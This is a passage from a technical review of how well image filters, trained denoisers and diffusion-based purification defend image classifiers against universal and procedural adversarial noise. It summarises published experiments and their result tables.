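The difference between the two families fits the frequency calculation, because a median filter can weaken the thin bands typical of harmful Perlin patterns but does little to the wide bands typical of harmful Gabor ones. Co and colleagues also suspect that the noise survived because its bands vary from the darkest to the lightest value allowed. They do not describe a comparison with a network retrained without the filter, so some of the improvement may be due to the retraining itself.

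### Why filters worked on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet

Yan and colleagues tested Gaussian, bilateral and median filters on ImageNet at about 12/255, using the same four networks as in their attack experiments. They concluded that filtering had no effect there. On CIFAR-10 the results were completely different. The two best methods were the bilateral filter and a denoising autoencoder, a small network trained to turn noisy pictures back into clean ones. For VGG-19, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

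| Noise | No defence | Bilateral filter | Denoising autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, 2D | 65.4% | 85.9% | 86.5% |
| Simplex, 3D | 65.1% | 86.0% | 86.2% |
| Simplex, 4D | 62.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Worley, 50 points | 71.4% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
| Worley, 100 points | 68.7% | 86.0% | 87.3% |

The undefended simplex scores duplicate another network's results, so the Worley rows are the safer comparison, and they show gains of 15 to 19 points. With the bilateral filter, accuracy is almost identical for all five patterns, which suggests that the filter removed nearly all of the noise's effect. The remaining errors (14%) are probably mistakes that the network makes on any filtered picture.

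Yan and colleagues suggest that the number of categories explains the contrast, since networks with many categories may be more vulnerable. They connect the bilateral filter's success to the "Frequency Principle", the finding that networks tend to learn the broad, slowly varying parts of their data first. In their view, a good filter keeps those parts and a little of the fine detail.

The evidence for the category explanation is weak. The median filter helped the retrained Inception v3 even with all 1,000 ImageNet categories, while JPEG compression failed to help against the same kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. One of the three works that Yan and colleagues cite in support links vulnerability to the number of input dimensions, which depends on image size, not the number of categories.

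Image size also matters more directly, because the filters work on a fixed number of pixels and the noise is much finer on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture is only 32 pixels wide, while the ImageNet networks take pictures at least 224 pixels wide. Yan and colleagues scaled the simplex noise to match, with a grid step of 40 pixels on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10. A 1-pixel blur leaves a 40-pixel wave at 99% of its strength but cuts a 4-pixel wave to 29%. Worley noise also gets finer, since 100 random points lie roughly 22 pixels apart in a 224-pixel-wide picture and about 3 apart in a 32-pixel-wide one.

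Pattern scale probably does not explain everything, though. The Perlin noise in the ImageNet test had a period of 60 pixels and a sine frequency of 36. The formula gives up to 36/60, or 0.6, bands per pixel where the underlying surface is steepest, so many bands should have been only a few pixels wide. A blur should have weakened them, but Yan and colleagues saw no benefit from filtering on ImageNet.

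Filters may work better when the network has been trained on filtered pictures. Without that training, a filter can cause as many errors as it prevents. The researchers downloaded their ImageNet networks ready-made but trained the CIFAR-10 networks themselves, and they do not say whether that training used filtered pictures. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) describes an ImageNet study by Guo and colleagues in which transformations such as JPEG and total-variation minimisation worked particularly well when the network had trained on transformed images. Those attacks were computed separately for each image, but training on transformed images should also help against universal noise.

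Pattern scale and training together fit the results better than the number of categories does. A direct test would use full-size images from ten ImageNet categories, retrain networks with and without each filter, and vary the width of the bands. If the number of categories explains the results, filters should work in this test even against broad bands and without retraining.

### Blur and compression on newer models

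Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, optimised a single universal noise pattern at 10/255 against SAM3, a model that outlines a chosen object and follows it through a video. On one set of test videos, the pattern reduced the model's score from 92.2 to 8.4 out of 100. The attack remained effective after Gaussian blur at four widths from 0.25 to 1 pixel. These settings are mild. At 0.25 pixels, even a wave that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 93% of its strength. A stronger blur might work better, but it would do more damage to the outlines that the model has to draw.

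Filters often appear much more effective against noise computed for one image at a time. In *MissClick*, an attack that was not designed to withstand filters succeeded on 75% of screenshots with OS-Atlas, but on fewer than 21% after either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a 1-pixel blur. *PDA* (2026) reports that JPEG compression raised the accuracy of attacked vision-language models from 25% to 51% on one dataset and from 45% to 68% on another. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that random image transformations raised the performance of undefended models from near zero to about the level of models built to resist attack.

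The choice of filter matters a great deal. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), blur alone kept classification accuracy at 69.7% under one attack. Rounding to eight levels with dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours to preserve local averages, gave only 6.4%. Rounding to three levels and then blurring gave 79.6%. Filter strength also matters. JPEG at quality 90 and reduction to 6 bits had little effect on the segmentation and object detection attacks in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026).

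Stronger filters alter the picture far more than the attack does. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested an attack that changes pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 grey levels on agents that operate a computer from screenshots. A 1-pixel blur cut the attack's success on Qwen3-VL from 93% to 25% but changed some pixel values by as much as 167 grey levels. On a screenshot, changes that large fall on text and the edges of buttons, which the agent has to read.

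Some per-image attacks also survive fixed filters. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack on six commercial models that accept images. The attack still succeeded 80% of the time on average after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 78% after reduction to 4 bits. Two earlier attacks in the same test succeeded 51% to 64% of the time under those filters.

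Good results against per-image noise are little evidence that filters will stop broad universal patterns. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that per-image attacks on CLIP rely on medium and high frequencies, and that attacks restricted to low frequencies work poorly. Filters that remove fine detail therefore remove much of what makes those attacks work, but they leave wide-banded Gabor noise in place. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also judges preprocessing to be of limited use against attacks that do not depend on fragile pixel-level noise. An extreme case is the attack on robot-control models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which is not limited to a small pixel budget. Even after JPEG compression at quality 10, it caused 90% of tasks to fail on one model and all of them on another.

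## Do trained denoisers remove the noise?

Trained denoisers undo most of the harm from universal patterns that resemble their training examples, but often much less from patterns made in other ways. Denoising worked well in one of the two tests on procedural noise described here and badly in the other. A denoiser is a neural network that learns from examples, so it could in principle remove a broad band of noise while keeping a real shadow of the same width, which a fixed filter cannot do.

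### Why pixel error is a poor target

The simplest way to train a denoiser $g$ is to attack a clean picture $x$, pass the attacked version $x'$ through $g$, and adjust $g$ until its output is as close as possible to $x$. Closeness here means a small total difference in pixel values:

$$\|g(x')-x\|_1 .$$

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained two denoisers this way and put each in front of Inception v3. One was an autoencoder, which compresses the picture through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it, losing fine detail. The other was a U-Net, which has extra connections that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. The U-Net also estimates the noise and subtracts it instead of rebuilding the whole picture.

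Pixel error was a poor guide to accuracy. On attacks at 16/255, the U-Net removed 62% of the pixel error, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. At 4/255, the autoencoder's output was about twice as far from the clean pictures as the attacked pictures were, yet accuracy rose from 14.5% to 51.4%.

To find out why, Liao and colleagues looked at the classifier's internal responses. If $f_l(x)$ stands for the responses of layer $l$ to picture $x$, the relative error that a changed picture $\tilde x$ causes in that layer is

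$$E_l=\frac{\|f_l(\tilde x)-f_l(x)\|_1}{\|f_l(x)\|_1}.$$

For the U-Net's output, this error started small and grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was close to the error for attacked pictures with no denoising, and far above the error for random noise. An error that grows by 20% at every layer is about 15 times as large after 15 layers. Sivamani (2019) notes in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* that the attacker's budget limits the change to the pixels but not the change inside the network.

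### Matching the classifier's responses

The high-level representation guided denoiser keeps the U-Net and changes the target. Training now minimises the difference in the classifier's responses:

$$\|f_l(g(x'))-f_l(x)\|_1 .$$

The classifier's own weights stay fixed. In one version, $l$ is the last convolutional layer, and in another it is the logits, the raw scores for each category. Liao and colleagues made the training attacks from 30,000 ImageNet pictures, at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Accuracy on Inception v3 was as follows:

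| Defence | Clean | Attacks that used Inception v3, 4/255 | The same, 16/255 | Attacks made on another network, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, pixel target | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel target | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, logit target | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The logit target made a large difference and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. A denoiser trained on 750 of the ImageNet categories also worked on the other 250, with 65.7% accuracy at 16/255. The denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained with that ResNet (71.7% against 72.9%).

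This denoiser does not strictly remove the noise, because its output contains more pixel noise than the attacked picture did. It cancels part of the perturbation and adds changes of its own that push the classifier back towards the right answer. It learned those changes from particular attacks, so they may not help against an unfamiliar texture.

Liao and colleagues tested their denoiser only against per-image attacks, not universal or procedural noise. They also generated those attacks without taking the denoiser into account. Athalye and Carlini later designed an attack that included the denoiser, and it reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

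Sivamani took the target responses from a separate network, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, partly to make the defence harder to attack as a single unit. Under a strong per-image attack on CIFAR-10, this gave 38.5% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for the guided denoiser. Sivamani did not test universal or procedural noise either.

### The Perturbation Rectifying Network

In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian built a denoiser specifically for universal noise, called the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN). The PRN processes the image before it enters a frozen classifier. It works at full resolution throughout and consists of a convolutional layer, five residual blocks that each add their input back to their output, and two more convolutional layers that return the result to three colour channels.

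The PRN has no pixel target. Training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L\big(f(g(x_i')),\ \hat k(x_i)\big),$$

where $\hat k(x_i)$ is the label that the classifier gives to the clean picture and $\mathcal L$ is the usual classification loss. The aim is to restore the classifier's original answer, whether or not it was right. About half of the training pictures carry no noise, so the PRN also learns to do little harm to clean ones.

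The 2016 algorithm for computing universal patterns is slow, which makes it hard to collect enough training examples. For each of three networks, CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet, the researchers computed 25 patterns limited to 10/255 and 25 limited by their Euclidean norm. Each pattern changed at least 80% of labels. The researchers used 20 patterns of each kind for training and the other five for testing.

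They then added synthetic patterns to each set of 20 to bring it to 250. To make one with a pixel limit of 10/255, the program starts from a blank pattern and repeatedly adds a randomly scaled copy of a randomly chosen real pattern until some pixel reaches the limit. It keeps the result if its Euclidean norm is at least the average for the real patterns. The synthetic patterns generally fool the classifier less often than the real ones, but adding them sped up training and improved the PRN.

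Passing a clean picture through the PRN sometimes lowers accuracy by 1% to 2%, so a separate detector first checks whether the picture carries a perturbation. The detector subtracts the PRN's output from its input, converts the difference to greyscale, and applies the discrete cosine transform, the step in JPEG compression that represents a picture as a mixture of waves. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of data, then classifies the picture as perturbed or clean from the strengths of those waves. The classifier receives the PRN's output if the detector finds a perturbation, and the original picture otherwise.

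The headline result is a "success rate" of up to 97.5%. This is not the share of attacks that the defence stopped. It is a ratio that the researchers call the defence rate:

$$\text{defence rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on the mixed test set, with the defence}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures, without it}} .$$

Each of the 10,000 new pictures in the mixed test set had a 50% chance of carrying one of the five test patterns. About half were clean, so a defence that failed on every attacked picture could still score 50%. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) later measured a score of 68.2% for an undefended GoogLeNet under the same kind of attack.

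If the defence did not reduce accuracy on the clean half, a score of 97.5% means that accuracy on the attacked half was 95% of normal, which is still a strong result. When the researchers used only pictures that GoogLeNet had classified correctly, the score was 94.9%. On the same assumption, about 90% of the attacked pictures kept the right label.

The 97.5% came from GoogLeNet, with a PRN trained on patterns limited to 10/255 and tested on patterns limited by the Euclidean norm. The full set of defence rates was:

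| Network | Tested at 10/255, trained on the same kind | Tested at 10/255, trained on the Euclidean kind | Tested on the Euclidean kind, trained on the same kind | Tested on the Euclidean kind, trained at 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 96.4% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| CaffeNet | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| VGG-F | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.5% | 90.0% |

The defence sometimes weakened a lot when the network changed, but only a little when the kind of limit on the noise changed. A PRN trained with VGG-F, whose design is similar to CaffeNet's, gave CaffeNet a defence rate of 93.5% against patterns at 10/255. One trained with GoogLeNet, whose design is quite different, gave it only 73.8%.

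All the training and test patterns in these experiments came from the 2016 algorithm or from mixtures of its output. The researchers did not try procedural noise.

### Repairing features inside the classifier

Borkar and colleagues moved the denoising inside the classifier. They first asked which of a layer's filters let the most noise through. A filter computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if no input changes by more than a certain amount, the output cannot change by more than that amount times the sum of the absolute weights:

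$$\|e_m\|_\infty\le\|W_m\|_1\,\|r\|_\infty .$$

$W_m$ contains the weights of filter $m$, $r$ is the change in the input and $e_m$ is the resulting change in the output. If a filter's absolute weights add up to 5, a change of 10 grey levels can shift its output by at most 50. The bound gives only the worst case, but its ranking of the filters in the first layers of CaffeNet and GoogLeNet correlated well with the noise that a universal pattern caused.

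To test how much these filters matter, Borkar and colleagues removed the noise from the most vulnerable half of the first layer's outputs and left the rest noisy. On 1,000 images, accuracy rose from 10% to 56% on CaffeNet, from 25% to 68% on GoogLeNet and from 25% to 67% on VGG-16, all within two percentage points of accuracy on clean images. This fits the idea that universal noise reduces accuracy through its effect on the early layers.

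A real defence does not have the clean outputs, so it has to estimate them. Selective feature regeneration adds a small trainable unit to each of at most six layers in the classifier. Each unit takes the outputs of the most vulnerable half of the layer's filters, passes them through four convolutional layers with a skip connection around them, and returns repaired versions. The method leaves the other half of the outputs and all the classifier's original weights unchanged. The units train on clean and attacked pictures with the ordinary classification loss.

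The training set contained 2,000 synthetic patterns made from 25 real ones. The recipe for mixing them is simpler than the PRN's:

$$v\leftarrow\alpha\,v_{\text{new}}+(1-\alpha)\,v ,$$

where $v_{\text{new}}$ is a randomly chosen real pattern and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Because each step is a weighted average, the mixture can never exceed the budget of the patterns in it. The program stops once the mixture's Euclidean norm exceeds that of the weakest real pattern.

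On the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, with patterns at 10/255 computed on each undefended network, accuracy was:

| Network | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 54.2% |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 55.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 65.3% |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 76.1% |

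The defence also helped against patterns computed on other networks, though not always by much. Against the pattern computed on VGG-16, the defence raised CaffeNet's accuracy from 43.1% to 45.7%. ResNet-152's accuracy with the defence was at least 76% whichever network the pattern came from.

Borkar and colleagues also raised the attack above the training budget on CaffeNet. They used the PRN's mixed test, in which half the pictures are clean, so 50% is again roughly the floor:

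| Budget | No defence | PRN with detector | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 59.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| 15/255 | 54.3% | 60.4% | 95.2% |
| 20/255 | 52.5% | 55.5% | 89.6% |
| 25/255 | 51.9% | 52.6% | 85.4% |

The PRN almost stops working once the noise is 1.5 times as strong as in training. This matters for procedural noise because the usual tests with Perlin and Gabor patterns use noise strengths of up to 16/255.

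### Universal patterns from other algorithms

The next test is the most informative one for noise of an unfamiliar kind. Borkar and colleagues took the PRN and their own defence, both trained only on patterns from the 2016 algorithm, and attacked them with patterns from six other methods. They also tested a published guided denoiser for ResNet-152. The scores again come from half-clean test sets:

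| Pattern | Network | No defence | PRN | Guided denoiser | Feature regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool (data-free) | CaffeNet | 64.5% | 72.9% | not tested | 94.1% |
| NAG (from a generator network) | CaffeNet | 67.0% | 66.0% | not tested | 84.0% |
| Singular vectors | CaffeNet | 81.5% | 73.2% | not tested | 91.4% |
| GAP (from a generator network) | ResNet-152 | 64.0% | 77.4% | 66.3% | 92.2% |
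| GD-UAP (data-free) | ResNet-152 | 72.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% | 91.4% |
| sPGD (gradient steps) | ResNet-152 | 67.1% | 82.3% | 93.2% | 97.6% |

The PRN generalises poorly. CaffeNet did better without it on two of the six patterns. Pixel deflection, which moves pixels at random and then smooths the image, needs no training and outscored the PRN on all six. The guided denoiser did very well against sPGD, which uses gradient steps like the per-image attacks the denoiser was trained on, but it barely helped against GAP.

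Feature regeneration did best in every test, but its results were uneven too. It recovered about 93% of the accuracy lost to sPGD, but only about half of that lost to NAG and to the singular-vector patterns. Borkar and colleagues did not test procedural noise. The singular-vector patterns are the closest substitute, because Khrulkov and Oseledets's method for making them can produce similar textures. But these patterns are fairly weak on CaffeNet, so the result is little evidence of how well the defence would work against a strong Perlin pattern.

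An independent test by Sun and colleagues was less favourable to feature regeneration. They attacked networks protected by it with universal patterns designed to produce a chosen wrong answer. The attacks produced that answer only 1.1% of the time, but average accuracy under attack was 46.8%, compared with about 69% for Sun and colleagues' own retraining method. They describe the two defences as comparable, which is true of the attacker's success rate but not of accuracy.

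Two simpler methods, which only shrink unusually large responses inside the network, left accuracy at about 15%, so suppressing strong features cannot replace repairing them. Long computing time is another drawback of feature regeneration. Sun and colleagues needed more than 40 minutes to compute one pattern with the 2016 algorithm, so the 25 real patterns would take about 17 hours. None of their tests used procedural noise.

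### Training on attacks from several networks

A denoiser may generalise better if its training attacks are more varied. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a U-Net on attacks computed on ten families of networks instead of one. These networks are the "sources" in the method's full name, multi-source adversarial perturbations elimination. The U-Net estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, and its training target is the correct label.

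After each small batch of pictures, a scheduling rule chooses the network that will produce the next batch of attacks. If network $i$ produced the last batch, the probability of choosing network $j$ is proportional to

$$\ln(1+W_{ij})\left(1-\frac{M_j}{\sum_k M_k}\right).$$

$W_{ij}$ measures how much the two networks' output scores differ, and $M_j$ counts how often the rule has already chosen network $j$. The rule therefore favours networks that differ from the last one and have been used less often.

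The main test used attacks at 8/255 against a ResNet-34, including attacks made on networks not used in training. Average accuracy was 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.4% on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet categories shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Clean accuracy on Mini-ImageNet fell from 76.4% to 74.9%. The same denoiser also protected two other classifiers without further training.

Most of the improvement in generalisation came from using several networks. On Mini-ImageNet, a denoiser trained on attacks from ResNet-34 alone lost 7.2 points when the attacks came from a network not used in training. Choosing among the source networks at random cut that loss to 2.7 points, and the scheduling rule cut it to 1.7. Attacks made on a vision transformer were harder to undo, probably because all the training attacks came from convolutional networks. Accuracy against them was 64% to 66%.

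Liu and colleagues tested only per-image attacks transferred from other networks, not universal or procedural noise, and iterative attacks designed around the denoiser cut its accuracy to between 0.1% and 2.3%. Their results support using varied training data in general, but do not show whether training on perturbations optimised against ten networks would help a denoiser remove Perlin bands.

Zhang and colleagues recently tested NRP, a 2020 denoiser trained on differences in features, against universal noise patterns from three optimisation methods at 10/255. After NRP, the patterns still changed 49% to 51% of labels on average across five networks. After JPEG compression they changed 68% to 80%, so the trained denoiser was clearly better than the fixed filter.

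The three patterns differed by 12 points after JPEG and by less than two after NRP. One likely reason is that NRP changes many labels regardless of the noise in the picture. Results on clean pictures would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues report only results under attack. They did not include procedural noise.

### Denoisers tested on Perlin, simplex and Worley noise

Yan and colleagues, who remarked in 2021 that there was almost no discussion of defences against procedural noise, had good results with a denoising autoencoder on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. A test on larger pictures went much worse. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, added one setting of Perlin noise to 999 street and vehicle photographs and ran the detector YOLOv5 on them. The noise was strong, at 30/255. Mean average precision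 was:

| Pictures | Overall | Loose match on position | Strict match on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| With Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| With Perlin noise, then denoised | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The autoencoder recovered about 5% of the overall loss. It helped the detector locate objects roughly but made it slightly worse at locating them exactly, which Song and colleagues attribute to lost detail.

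This is weak evidence against trained denoisers, because the autoencoder was trained only to copy clean pictures, with pixel error as the target, and never to remove noise. Its middle layer was also large enough for the noise to pass through along with the picture, since it holds 1,280,000 numbers and a picture of 400 by 400 pixels has only 480,000 colour values. A fairer test would train the denoiser on many random Perlin patterns, with the detector's responses as the target, and then try it on settings not used in training. Song and colleagues suggest a deeper network and a target based on the detector's responses.

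## What do diffusion models and random smoothing add?

Diffusion models add a way to clean images without training on any attack, and random smoothing adds a mathematical guarantee. In the one direct comparison on universal noise, diffusion purification left fewer labels changed than JPEG compression or a trained denoiser. The guarantee only covers changes far smaller than universal noise at the usual budgets. On ImageNet, the certificates described below cover a change of at most about one grey level in every pixel value.

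### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to undo random noise. In training, a program adds Gaussian noise to clean pictures, anywhere from a trace to complete static, and a network learns to estimate the noise at every level. To generate a picture, the program starts from static and removes a little noise at a time. Purification adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect picture, then runs the denoising steps from that noise level.

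Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, named this method DiffPure. Let $x_a$ be the attacked picture and $t^*$ the chosen step, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (static). The first stage computes

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\beta$ sets how quickly the noise builds up. As $t^*$ grows, the picture fades and the noise takes over. In the second stage, a solver moves from $t^*$ back to 0 in small steps, and at each one the network estimates which change would make the picture more like its training pictures. The classifier then receives the result. The same purifier can stand in front of any classifier.

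The added noise is much stronger than the attack. The usual schedule raises $\beta$ from 0.1 to 20, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. At $t^*=0.15$, which Nie and colleagues used for ImageNet, $\alpha$ is about 0.79. If the noisy image is rescaled to restore the picture's original contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of about 66 grey levels, four times an attack budget of 16/255.

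### Choosing the step

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures never move further apart as the same noise process runs on both. They also bound the distance between the purified picture $\hat x$ and the clean picture $x$:

$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le\|\epsilon_a\|_2+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s,\qquad \gamma(t^*)=\tfrac12\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds .$$

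Here $\epsilon_a$ is the perturbation, $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last two terms start at zero and grow with $t^*$, so the bound allows more damage as more noise is added. The first term never shrinks, so the bound does not show that purification brings a picture closer to the clean one.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, report how the choice of step affects DiffPure on ImageNet. They used ResNet-50 and a per-image attack at 4/255 that takes many gradient steps:

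| Step $t^*$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| 0.3 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 0.4 | 61.7% | 41.7% |

Raising the step from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers both scores. The best step also depends on the attack, so a defender who does not know what noise to expect has to guess. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues got their best results at 0.075 against one pixel-limited attack and at 0.15 against an attack that shifts pixels to new positions.

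Purification does not recover the original pixels. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that attacks at 8/255 moved CIFAR-10 images an average Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the clean versions, and that purification increased the distance to 3.64. Most of that change comes from the purifier's own random noise.

To separate the two effects, Liu and Wei held the random draws fixed and purified many slightly different versions of one picture. The versions' typical distance from their centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. Purification therefore shrinks the differences between nearby pictures, including the difference an attack makes, while adding random changes that the classifier mostly tolerates.

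### From DiffPure to the methods of 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of per-image attacks. That was about five points above the best adversarially trained model with the same architecture and no extra training data. Later evaluations found a robust accuracy of only about 46% for DiffPure. On ImageNet at 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 40.9% with ResNet-50, three points above the best adversarially trained model.

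The oblivious version of the ImageNet test is more relevant to procedural noise. When Nie and colleagues computed the attack on ResNet-50 alone, accuracy after purification was 67.0%. Accuracy on purified clean images was 67.8%, so the attack lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points.

With the defence at $t^*=0.15$, one ImageNet picture took 17.1 seconds on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, compared with 0.06 seconds for the classifier alone. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so the 17.1 seconds cover 150 steps at about 0.11 seconds each.

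Many of those steps may be unnecessary. *ADBM* (2024) reports the effect of cutting DiffPure's denoising stage from 100 steps to one. With the usual sampler, which adds fresh randomness during denoising, clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 17.6%. With DDIM, a sampler that adds none, it fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy stayed at about 41%.

Several newer methods change where the noise is added. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the classifier's internal responses to find the regions that most influence its decision, and adds more noise there. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) lists the method's official ImageNet settings as 0.4 inside those regions and 0.2 outside, with 200 denoising steps. It also runs a version with only four network evaluations. In that paper's own test on 256 ImageNet images, the original method scored 69.5, compared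 with the published 74.5.

DiffPure's time per step gives a rough idea of what these versions would cost on the same hardware for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels:

| Method | Denoising work | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, $t^*=0.15$ | 150 steps | 17.1 s (measured) |
| Divide and Conquer, official version | 200 steps | 23 s or more (estimate) |
| Divide and Conquer, short version | 4 evaluations | about 0.5 s (estimate) |
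| DiffPure with DDIM | 1 step | about 0.1 s (estimate) |

Current processors are faster than the V100, but even a tenth of a second is hundreds of times longer than a Gaussian blur takes. Larger images take longer if the purifier cleans them tile by tile.

In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) save time differently, by smoothing the picture with a fixed filter and then restoring its detail with a diffusion model built for enlarging small pictures. They report an average 44-fold speed-up over existing diffusion defences.

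FreqPure, a frequency-domain method from Pei, Ma and colleagues, is meant to keep more of the original picture. It splits both the attacked picture and the current estimate into waves of different widths. At every denoising step, it adjusts the broadest waves in the estimate so that their strength matches the attacked picture and their positions stay close to those in the attacked picture. In the test tabulated above, FreqPure reached 71.9% clean and 59.8% robust accuracy. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses the same step and also varies the noise it adds.

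### The direct test on universal noise

Zhang and colleagues also ran DiffPure in their test of JPEG compression and the trained denoiser NRP against universal patterns. When the attacker made the patterns with 10,000 training pictures, those from the three methods changed 92% to 96% of labels on average with no defence and 38% to 40% after DiffPure. The DiffPure figures are 11 to 12 points lower than those for NRP and 30 to 41 points lower than those for JPEG compression.

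As with NRP, without results on clean pictures it is unclear how many of these labels purification changed by itself. All 15 combinations of network and method gave results between 36% and 41%, which suggests that purification alone changed many of the labels.

Diffusion-based purification does not remove every universal noise pattern. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a single pattern that people can add to their photographs to stop image generators from editing them. The pattern remained highly effective after purification. This result does not include an error rate for classifiers.

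### Broad bands and fine ones

There appears to be no published test of diffusion purification on Perlin, Gabor, simplex or Worley noise. The claims below about these textures are inferences from how purification works and from tests on other disturbances.

Gaussian noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it averages out over an area. With a standard deviation of 66 grey levels at each pixel, the average over a square of $k\times k$ pixels varies by only $66/k$. Suppose that an attack brightens a square patch by 12 grey levels:

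| Width of the patch | Variation in its average brightness from the added noise |
|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 66 grey levels |
| 2 pixels | 33 |
| 6 pixels | 11 |
| 18 pixels | 3.7 |

The added noise hides the 2-pixel-wide patch, but the 18-pixel patch still stands out clearly. An 18-pixel patch is as wide as the bright half of a wave that repeats every 36 pixels, so broad bands should also survive the first stage. The denoising stage will remove them only if they look unlike the images the diffusion model was trained on.

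Tests on fog suggest that diffusion models may not remove universal adversarial noise. *Back to the Source* (2022) used a diffusion model to repair ImageNet pictures with various kinds of damage. It removed fine, local noise well but failed on fog, frost and changes in brightness, which affect large areas of a picture. The paper suggests that the model leaves fog in because its training data contained similar natural pictures. The benchmark's fog is also a procedural texture, drawn with a fractal algorithm, though it changes pixels by far more than 16/255. Liu and Wei similarly find that purification largely preserves changes that resemble natural variation between pictures.

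Colour may be another weakness. Nie and colleagues concede that DiffPure cannot handle colour-related damage, and *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found diffusion purifiers more sensitive to it than non-diffusion purifiers. This could make them less effective against the version of Worley noise with red dots.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers by changing pixel values, the strength of the waves in a picture, the positions of those waves, or combinations of these. On ResNet-50 the changes were mostly fine. On the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B they lay mainly in the middle and low frequencies. DiffPure at $t^*=0.15$ gave these average accuracies:

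| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Clean, purified | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 7.5% | 70.1% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | under 0.1% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Purification recovered the most accuracy on the two classifiers with the broader perturbations, so low frequency alone is not enough to defeat it. But the optimiser fitted each attack to a single image and kept the perturbation as small as possible. Amerehi and Healy had to magnify the perturbations 20 times to make them visible in print. Perturbations this small may fail after any small change to the image, while a strong Perlin or Gabor pattern does not depend on such precise values.

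The newer methods could do worse than DiffPure on adversarial noise that forms wide bands or covers the whole image. Dai and colleagues first apply a smoothing filter, which doesn't remove wide bands, and the second stage may then treat the bands as part of the scene. Divide and Conquer adds less noise outside the regions that matter most to the classifier, so a texture that covers the whole image would keep more of its strength there.

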